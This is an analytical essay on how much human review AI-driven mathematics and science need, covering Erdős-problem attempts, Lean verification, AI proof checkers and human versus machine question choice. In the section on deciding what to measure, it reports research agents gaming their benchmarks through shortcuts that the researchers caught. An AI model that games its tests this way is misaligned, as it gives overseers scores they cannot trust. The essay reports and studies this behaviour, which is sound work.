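The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of questions the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left for others to answer. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used Google's Gemini to attempt 700 that the site listed as open. The attempts were written in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier passed 212 of them. A first round of human review cut these to 27.

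Of the 200 candidate solutions with a final grade, 137 were wrong. Another 50 answered a misreading of the question, and only 13 were valid answers to the question as Erdős meant it. Eight of those 13 already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new. Finding earlier solutions took the reviewers longer than anything else. A week after posting the paper, they moved one more problem from the new solutions to the rediscoveries.

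The time people spend per valid result is the time to read one candidate divided by the fraction of candidates that are valid. With 13 valid out of 200, people read about 15 candidates for each valid result and 40 for each one that seemed new. If reading a candidate takes an hour, each valid result takes about 15 hours. If it takes a day, each valid result takes about three working weeks.

Checking takes less time when it is done in two stages. Suppose the first pass took an hour for each of the 212 candidates and a specialist then spent eight hours on each of the 27 that remained. Checking would take about 33 hours for each valid result, compared with 130 if the specialist had spent eight hours on each of the 212. The AI verifier also saved time, because without it people would have had to read all 700 attempts, or 54 for each valid result, assuming the verifier rejected no valid ones.

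By the same formula, more output can also make checking worse. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. If a laboratory moves on to harder problems and the valid share falls from 6.5% to 1%, people have to read 100 candidates for each valid result. They have to read fewer if better models make fewer mistakes, so the amount of review depends on whether AI improves faster than people raise the difficulty of their questions.

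### What a proof checker takes over

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. A perfect check of this kind would have removed the 137 wrong candidates from the Erdős study, leaving 63 for people to read. That is about five for each valid result instead of 15.

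Formal verification also changes how often people have to read proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model had up to $300 and 72 hours per conjecture and had to prove it or its negation in Lean. A program called Comparator then compiled each submission in isolation and accepted it only if it proved exactly the trusted statement, used no unapproved assumptions and passed a recheck from scratch by Lean's kernel. Otherwise, a model could redefine a term so that a hard conjecture became trivially true.

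GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two conjectures, and the other four models scored nothing, so 340 attempts produced two successes. If every attempt had ended in a plausible-looking written proof, experts would have had to read 170 proofs for each success. With Lean, they read none of the failures. People mainly had to make sure the statements were right before any model started. Volunteers had already written 50 of the statements for a public library, and Bloom, the second author, checked the 18 that software had translated. He would not have to check them again if 50 more models made attempts.

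First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on unpublished results from their own research, shows how much reviewing is needed when there is no formal check. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, its second round used 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three on each. At six hours per review, the figure Hebenstreit and colleagues cite for journals, that is roughly 470 to 700 hours of work, which the organisers would have to repeat for every new system. The referees judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

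Formal proof therefore shifts human work from reviewing proofs to setting problems, where people say exactly what would count as an answer. This helps most when a laboratory makes many attempts at a few questions. If it asks ten times as many questions, people have ten times as many statements to check, though each is much shorter than a proof.

Formalising a proof takes more machine time but adds nothing to what people have to read. When OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, it said that its model took 88 hours to find the argument and another 17, about a fifth more, to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But formalising isn't always possible. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may have a correct argument and still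 fail to formalise it, because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument relies on.

### What the kernel can't judge

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, emphasises throughout that a checked proof doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. The formal and intended statements can differ only slightly. In the 2010s a team led by Thomas Hales produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A later reader noticed that one bound in the underlying argument allowed a different constant for each packing, when the intended claim needed a single constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

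Resolving a formal statement of a problem doesn't always solve the problem itself. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős's problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. One problem used the word "density", which has at least three technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third is still open.

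In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a person who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs has to read only the statements, about a quarter of 1% of the material.

Reading these statements is harder than their length suggests. They contain 218 definitions written specially for them, although Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians have vetted, already covers much of the same material. A reader has to compare each new definition with its usual meaning. For the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them, the statement has 223 lines and 22 such definitions. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right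 person could read it in an afternoon, but that certifying it could take days for someone who knows the algebra, reads Lean fluently and has the time. OpenAI's files listed the whole set as "agent-reviewed".

Four weeks after publication, mathematicians still hadn't settled whether the Connes result was right. A critique that appeared within a day argued that the constructed groups fail a condition the conjecture requires. Others found an apparent error in the critique, whose text looked machine-written. Some people asked language models which side was right.

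Kallel and El Louadi treat disputes of this type as taking the most work to settle, because reading the statement isn't enough. That seems too pessimistic for a counterexample. The formal statement includes the disputed condition with its standard definition, so the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it. Any groups that meet the stated conditions are enough, however somebody found them. Checking that the 22 definitions mean what they should is a bounded task for a specialist, though nobody had publicly done it.

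Cost explains part of that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 in tokens. One specialist checking one statement for a day would cost the same, at the $2,000 a day assumed earlier for a researcher. In Kallel and El Louadi's formula, if the specialists in a field can spare *H* hours a year for checking and each claim takes *a* hours to check, they can settle at most *H*/*a* claims a year, however cheap the claims become to produce. For example, twenty specialists who each spare five days a year can settle 50 claims that take two days each.

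They also argue that software can't do this part of the job even in principle. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and then somebody would have to check that version. So no proof can establish the match, but that doesn't mean a person has to judge it, since a language model can also compare the informal question with the formal statement. Whether that's good enough depends on how often the model is wrong.

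Reviewers check more than correctness. Scientific American reported that experts who read the August results complained that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The kernel cannot detect this. Reading can also produce new mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent that took just under five hours to find a counterexample to a conjecture about matroids, which are structures that generalise independence in geometry and networks. People who studied the counterexample turned it into a general method and used it to disprove a second conjecture, a possibility the agent had missed.

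Proofs that nobody reads could soon be common. According to Liu, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. He released it as a Lean file, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. If the file states the hypothesis correctly and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, mathematicians can believe the result without reading the proof, but they will learn little from it until somebody works out why the hypothesis is true.

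### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

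If a journal sent each manuscript to two referees for six hours each, the reviews would take 12 hours, four times the machine's three hours. Reviewing all 722 would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Six hours is probably too low. When AI systems submitted answers to First Proof's opening round in February, Scientific American expected that experts would need days to vet them and that originality would be harder to judge than correctness.

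Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the release's main results have a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half went out without full verification. If 42% holds across the 372 families, people have to read the full arguments for about 216 of them and check the formal statements for the rest.

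OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A Lean proof would have caught the sign error before anyone saw the manuscripts.

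Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because errors are found only in manuscripts that somebody checks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, and he expects acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

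How long a text takes to read also depends on how well it is written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the texts he read cited other people's work better than before. Even the guide to the release runs to about 40 pages.

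Better writing could reduce reading time, but so far people often have to do the rewriting. Liu describes two mathematicians who used Pharos, a team of AI agents, to put two problems into a common framework. The agents wrote a manuscript in under an hour and later improved its numerical bounds. The mathematicians then spent several days, with help from another AI model, simplifying the proof and making it clear enough to post.

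### Asking AI to do the reading

If people can't read everything, an AI reviewer could reject the worst of it. To test such a reviewer on proofs, researchers limit the share of correct proofs it may reject, often to 5%, and measure the share of wrong proofs it catches.

Liu reports such figures for OSVerify, which splits the work between two agents. One breaks a proof into pieces and suggests possible errors, and the other decides whether each error is real and whether it is serious. The idea is that a language model is better at confirming a suggested error than at finding one. The table gives results for a weak model, chosen to imitate the case where problems are too hard for the checker. The first column of figures is for problems based on an undergraduate competition, and the second is for research-level problems.

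| Method | Wrong competition proofs caught | Wrong research proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the single judge could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every proof. Liu works with the people who built OSVerify, and stronger models should do better. Still, the gap between competition and research problems suggests that checking gets harder as the mathematics becomes less familiar.

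We can estimate how much reading such a reviewer would have saved in the Erdős study, where people read about 15 candidates for each valid answer. The estimate depends on whether the reviewer also detects correct proofs that answer a misreading of the question.

| Share of bad candidates the AI catches | Readings per valid result if it also catches misread questions | Readings if it treats those as correct |
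|---|---|---|
| 62.3% | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 89.6% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 4.8 |

The table is optimistic because an AI verifier had already passed these candidates, and the errors that get past one AI are probably harder for the next to catch.

Good evidence supports that worry. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested 225 formal statements of problems that should each have one answer, but for which Lean had accepted more than one. Two AI judges from different companies assessed whether each statement was faithful to the original problem. They agreed 90.7% of the time, and both judged the same 17 statements faithful. When the researchers pointed out that Lean accepted two answers, both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. Models sometimes give way under pressure, but this objection was valid.

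If all 225 statements were unfaithful, GPT missed 17 and Gemini missed 37, including all 17 that GPT missed, so adding Gemini as a second judge would have made no difference. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect them to share only about three. Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Repeating the check can fail for the same reason. Liu and two colleagues used AI to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three of the strongest models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify, running on an older model, found one. If each round had an independent one-in-two chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it about once in 4,000 tries. Either the error was extremely hard to find or the rounds tended to miss the same errors. OSVerify also found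 a real mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after revision.

The risk of formalizing the wrong claim is greatest when the same model does everything. For the August results, OpenAI's model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then wrote the Lean proofs. If the model misinterprets a question, it may repeat the error in the formal statement, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. Using a different model for the statement would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. A specialist who reads the statement is a more independent check.

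An AI reviewer can also decline to judge the cases it isn't sure of. *Theoria* (2026) tested such a checker on 185 expert-level questions with known answers. The checker certified 105 answers, all of which were right when the graders gave credit for defensible differences from the answer key. People would have had to read only the other 80, or 43%. If the same share applied to the invented project with ten times the execution, review would fall from 50 days to about 22, and the speed-up would rise from 15.6 to about 28. People would probably have to read a larger share of the answers to research questions, because those questions have no answer key and often no single short answer.

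People could also check a sample of what the AI passes. If a reviewer reads 60 accepted results at random and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted results are wrong. The sample can stay at 60 whether the machines produce 1,000 results or a million, so review would stop growing with output. Drexler's view depends on this.

Sampling gives an error rate, though, without showing which results are wrong. That may be acceptable for a list of drug candidates, since laboratories will test the best ones anyway. It is much less acceptable when results build on one another, as the withdrawn manuscripts did. Danus, an earlier version of Pharos, proved one theorem using 499 smaller facts that an AI verifier had accepted. If one accepted fact in 100 were false, and mistakes were independent, the chance that all 499 were true would be under 1%. If one in 1,000 were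 false, the chance would be 61%.

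## Whether people choose better questions than machines

A laboratory that lets people choose its questions may finish fewer projects in a year and still achieve more, if those projects are worth more on average:

Value per year = projects per year × average value per project

Suppose a project takes T days when a machine picks the question almost instantly, and d days longer when a person picks it. In a year of 250 working days, a laboratory that runs one project at a time then finishes 250/(T + d) projects instead of 250/T. It produces the same total value if the person's questions are worth 1 + d/T times as much as the machine's. In the invented project, d is three days and T depends on how long everything else takes.

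| Everything except the choice of question | Machine chooses | Person chooses | How much more her questions must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution 100 times faster, except for a 30-day experiment; people review | 35.6 days | 38.6 days | 8% |
| Execution 10 times faster; people review | 14.2 days | 17.2 days | 21% |
| Execution 100 times faster; people review | 5.9 days | 8.9 days | 51% |
| Execution and review 100 times faster | 1.0 days | 4.0 days | 309% |

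When an experiment is slow, the three days a scientist spends choosing a question add little to the total time, so her questions need to be only slightly better than the machine's to justify the delay. When machines do everything else in a day, her questions have to be worth about four times as much as the machine's, because each one takes four days to choose and test instead of about one.

A scientist's projects don't have to be better than a machine's if she can choose the next question while the machines work on the last one. But if she has more machines than she can keep busy, her projects have to be worth 60% more on average, because in 250 days she could review 50 projects that a machine had chosen but choose and review only about 31 of her own. There is little evidence on whether people choose questions that are this much better, and much of it is about choosing an approach to a question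 that people had already set.

### Five drug targets

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares drug targets proposed by an AI system, Co-Scientist, with targets picked by a scientist. Liver fibrosis is scarring that can end in liver failure. The team asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the genetic code, might contribute to it. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, a Stanford geneticist and co-author, picked two other targets from his own reading. According to Google DeepMind (2026), he chose them because they featured prominently in research on fibrosis. Drugs against one of them had already reduced scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment.

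The team tested the drugs on tiny clusters of human liver tissue, grown from stem cells and treated with a protein that causes scarring. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked the scarring without harming the cells, while the drug against the third didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment.

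With only five targets, chance could explain the result. If two of the five were going to work whoever picked them, both would fall among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance alone. People also influenced Co-Scientist's choices, since *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses. The laboratory's own experience was useful too, as drugs against three other proteins, which it had found effective in earlier work, reduced scarring again.

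Peltz's team had also chosen the disease, the epigenomic angle and the test, so the comparison was only about where to look for an answer. Penadés, the microbiologist whose own explanation Co-Scientist ranked first, had likewise supplied the puzzle. A random ordering of the five explanations would have put the right one first one time in five, so its presence on the list is more impressive than its rank. The company that makes Co-Scientist publicised this success, but one case can't show how often the system finds the right explanation.

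### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They wanted training methods that would stop small language models from misbehaving in ten ways, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities received no credit.

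Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

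The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The number of attempts matters a great deal when only the best result counts. If each human idea had a 10% chance of passing some threshold and each machine idea only 2%, at least one of four human ideas would pass it 34% of the time, and at least one of 150 machine ideas 95% of the time. Anthropic suggested in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), about an earlier experiment, that the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of "taste".

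A second part of the study tested human direction more directly. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs, each started from one of the researchers' ideas, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The guided agents had to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve it, and could abandon it only after a fair try. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either.

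By the break-even formula, an edge of zero doesn't justify any delay. It doesn't justify much expense either. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, so an idea could cost up to $1,200, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in inference. But every run, guided or not, began with the same survey of the research literature, so the agents may already have had much of what the researchers knew. People had also chosen the failures and built the benchmarks. The result counts against paying experts to suggest methods for a problem that already has a good way to score solutions, but leaves open who should choose the problem.

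### When vague directions helped

Four months earlier, a similar experiment at Anthropic had suggested the opposite. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the nine agents that worked on training a strong model using only a weaker one's guidance. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two researchers. Each agent had received a different starting direction. Nine agents without directions progressed more slowly and finished lower, because they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels. Even so, according to Anthropic, they closed almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

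The directions were deliberately vague. One agent was told that it might use tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another that it might give some training examples more weight. The agents did worse when they had to follow a detailed workflow of proposing ideas, then writing a plan, then writing the code.

The two studies used different models and problems, and the April comparison had only one team of nine in each condition, so luck may explain some of the disagreement. The April agents probably benefited from being sent in different directions, rather than from anything the people knew about those directions. In the August runs, the range of ideas the agents explored was not clearly related to their scores. A person can write nine vague sentences in minutes, and a language model could probably write them as well.

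People contributed far more by deciding what to measure. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, and the agents still found shortcuts. On the mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the weaker model. On the coding questions, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the half-point gain was within the noise.

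If nobody had caught the shortcuts, the laboratory would have collected high scores, but the average value per project in the formula would have been close to zero. Running more projects could not have made up for that. It is therefore easier to justify people spending time on deciding what counts as an answer than on suggesting how to find one.

### How much help the better papers had

Another way to look for a human edge is to test whether research goes better when people do more of it. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) analysed a conference they organised in October 2025, where AI systems were the first authors of the papers. Authors had to report how much of the work AI did at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. Three language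 models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, human experts then read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

Work in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of the submissions but 14.9% of the accepted papers. About 59 such papers were submitted and seven were accepted, a rate of roughly 12%, compared with 21% for everything else. At the average rate for all submissions, about 11 would have been accepted, and a difference of four papers could easily be luck.

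The gap also nearly disappears under a looser definition that counts papers in which AI did more than half of every stage. These made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. If human involvement helped, a small amount may have been enough. People contributed more to the hypothesis and design than to the analysis and writing, and some authors complained that the models struggled to come up with new ideas. But authors who cared more about their papers may have both contributed more and written better papers, and all the figures are self-reported.

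Schmidgall and colleagues avoided that problem in 2025 by running their system, Agent Laboratory, both with and without human feedback. They reported that feedback at each stage improved the resulting papers. But a person supplied the research idea in both modes, so the comparison measures the value of feedback and doesn't test whether people choose better questions. Both studies also used models that are now more than a year old.

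### Can models tell which ideas will work?

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of predicting which questions and experiments will prove worthwhile. In 2026, several groups began testing language models for this skill.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals across four fields. They measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in choosing which papers to cite and 18% in the ideas themselves. They could find the topics and methods a field was taking up, but rarely proposed the concrete plans its researchers went on to pursue.

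This is the clearest sign of a difference between people and machines, but it doesn't measure quality. A proposal scores well if people had the same idea, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly, and a popular but mistaken one would score well. Human researchers also have an advantage on a test of predicting what human researchers will do.

Other tests use results instead of agreement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to pick which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark, using published leaderboards as the answer key. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent reads a new paper and proposes five inexpensive experiments. Before any of them runs, it forecasts which will reach a threshold fixed in advance and ranks the five. Testing against results matters because, as *rTaste* points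 out, people's verdicts on an idea can change once somebody carries it out.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. A model that predicts well can skip experiments with predictable results and use its computing power on uncertain ones. The testers divide each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. On that scale, guessing that a new experiment will equal the best score so far gives an average error of 0.56. This rule requires no understanding of the experiment, so a model has to beat it to show any taste.

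Being slightly better than a machine at choosing questions can make up for the extra time a person takes, but only if the rest of the project is slow. Suppose a laboratory always chooses between two ideas, only one of which works, and a machine picks the right one 60% of the time. If the invented project includes a 30-day experiment, a person who takes three days to choose must be right 65% of the time to make up for the delay. With no such experiment and execution 100 times faster, she must be right 90% of the time. If machines also do the review, even perfect choices wouldn't make up for her three days.

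People may have an edge in such predictions because they know about failures that nobody published. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of battery materials that several laboratories have tried and dropped without publishing the results. A model trained only on published papers would keep proposing them. But a laboratory can give a model this knowledge. The same paper cites a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on their unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing the conditions for making new ones.

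Forecasting results is also only part of research taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting from choosing what to do next in a particular project. A model might correctly predict which of two training methods will perform better without being able to judge whether either is worth studying.

### Judgment as a way to narrow a search

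The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, define human judgment as the ability to recognise what a real or imagined state of the world means, in practice and for our values. They model a team's scientific productivity as its productivity at generating questions, ideas, designs and tests, multiplied together. Doubling any one of these therefore doubles the whole, and a team that is very bad at one achieves almost nothing.

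New ideas, in their model, are combinations of old ones. Twenty existing ideas can combine in 2²⁰ − 1 ways, which is more than a million. No team can look at them all, so the model assumes that a team examines a number proportional to the stock of ideas, about 0.69 for each. With 20 ideas, that comes to about 14 combinations. The chance of finding one good enough to pursue is

p = 1 − e^(−bJ)

where J is the number of combinations the team examines and b is the chance that any one of them is good enough. With 14 combinations and b at 1%, p is 13%. With b at 2%, it is 24%.

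The team uses judgment to choose which 14 of the million combinations deserve attention, which determines b, and to recognise a good combination when it comes across one. Agrawal and colleagues think choosing relies more on intuition and recognising more on deliberate reasoning.

A machine could search more widely with worse judgment and still do better. If it examined 1,400 combinations, each with a 0.1% chance of being good enough, the same formula gives it a 75% chance of finding one, about three times that of the team whose b was 2%. This example goes beyond the chapter's model, which limits the size of the search, and it works only if something other than a person can recognise the good combination. If a scientist had to look at all 1,400, the time saved in choosing would be spent on review.

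Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that good judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, though they allow that machines may eventually acquire it. Their examples suggest that the human part can be small. In a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan, an algorithm altered defendants' mug shots to make them look more like those of people whom judges release before trial. The algorithm had already found the patterns, so human viewers only had to describe what had changed. They named two features, how well-groomed the defendants were and how full their faces were, and researchers could turn each into a hypothesis to test.

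A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, often comes up in this debate. It claimed that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials discovered at a large company, and that the best scientists gained most because they could judge which of the tool's suggestions to test. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings, and asked for its withdrawal. Arguments for the value of human judgment that rely on this paper therefore need other evidence.

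### Who narrows the range of questions

Even if machines chose each question well, they might all choose similar ones. The evidence most often cited is a study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, covering 41.3 million research papers. *Agentic AI Scientists* reports that scientists in the study who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

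*Agentic AI Scientists* attributes the narrowing to the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. AI tools need plenty of data and a numerical measure to optimise, so scientists who have them drift towards questions that offer both. In the search for battery materials, for example, it is easier to optimise how well a material conducts ions than how easily a factory could make it.

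This account is plausible, but it describes people choosing questions with a new tool. Scientists presumably picked most of the topics in those 41.3 million papers, so the study gives no reason to think that keeping people in charge of the choice would preserve breadth. The loss of breadth is also small compared with the threefold difference in papers, although losing a few neglected questions may harm a field more than their number suggests.

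In *Agentic AI Scientists*, Bisht and colleagues also tested machines alone. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as alike as repeated answers from a single model. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

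That experiment compared models with one another, so it doesn't show whether ten scientists would have differed more. The August study offers a rough comparison. Left alone, Chen and colleagues' agents were highly conformist, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy relied on one established approach. But a language model rated the researchers' ideas no more novel than the agents' winning methods. The researchers' ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' methods scored 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard any method that wasn't new enough, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66, with no loss on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

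People have their own reasons to stay close to what is known. Peltz picked targets that were already prominent in his field, and grant panels and tenure committees reward safe projects. Whole fields can also resist a surprising result. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted rules, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before he won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues use the story to argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would have dismissed his result, but most of Shechtman's colleagues dismissed it too. The discovery survived because he kept believing his measurement, and science depends on having enough people who do that.

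An instruction can get AI agents to choose more adventurous questions within hours, while changing what tenure committees reward takes years. Someone still has to give the instruction and accept that some experiments will be wasted as a result.

### Who decides what matters

Every comparison so far uses some measure of value, such as less scarring, a higher benchmark score or a published paper. Chenhao Tan thinks this leaves out the main reason for people to choose. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025), he argues, much as Musslick and colleagues do, that a discovery's value depends on human needs. He therefore sees science as deciding where limited money, time and attention should go, and he argues that a machine can't be held accountable for such decisions, even if it becomes good at making some of them.

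The claim about accountability is a weaker reason than it seems for people to make each choice themselves. A laboratory head already answers for questions her students chose, and she could answer for a machine's choices in the same way, by approving them or taking the blame. Tan would probably reply that she can't take responsibility for work she doesn't understand, since he thinks scientists gain their understanding partly by choosing. He compares automating that process to using a forklift at the gym. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn about overseers losing their skills, and neither they nor Tan estimate how quickly this might happen. Tan also has an interest in the argument because he built a website where scientists rate and select research ideas.

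His claim about values is stronger. If a question's importance depends on what people want, a machine can at best predict that importance. It may predict well in familiar cases and badly when people disagree or haven't said what they want. In the MYC case, for example, the student hadn't mentioned her deadline or budget.

Tan wants people to select throughout a project, deciding which directions to drop as well as which to start, but his argument leaves open how often they have to choose. Judgments about what matters tend to change slowly. A charity that wants to prevent blindness can state that goal once and keep it for decades, while the best drug to test next may change every week. The weekly decision is mostly a prediction about what will work, and experiments on agents have so far found no human advantage in such predictions large enough to justify a delay of days.

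## What happens as execution gets faster and rivals drop the human step

A laboratory that has people choose its questions and check its answers needs eight human days for each run of the invented project, however fast its machines are. That is a small handicap when execution takes 92 days, but a large one if execution takes hours and a rival has machines do the choosing and checking too.

### The gap at three speeds

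If the rival's machines speed up problem-setting and review as much as execution, all 100 days of the old project shrink by the same factor. The laboratory that keeps people still needs eight days for problem-setting and review, plus whatever is left of the other 92. In the last column, 30 of those 92 days go to an experiment that neither laboratory can speed up.

| Execution becomes | People choose and review | Rival without people | How many times slower with people | The same, with a 30-day experiment |
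|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 17.2 days | 10 days | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 100 times faster | 8.92 days | 1 day | 8.9 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 times faster | 8.09 days | 0.1 days | 81 | 1.27 |

If execution runs s times faster, the laboratory with people takes 0.92 + 0.08s times as long as its rival, so the ratio grows without limit even though the lag never exceeds eight days. When the work includes the 30-day experiment, the ratio levels off at 38/30, or about 1.27, because neither laboratory can finish in less than 30 days.

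Whether the eight days or the 81-fold ratio matters more depends on how the answer will be used. A patient who needs one treatment waits about a week longer. At the highest speed, a company that keeps the human step would finish about 31 projects in a year of 250 working days if each built on the last, while a rival without that step would finish 2,500.

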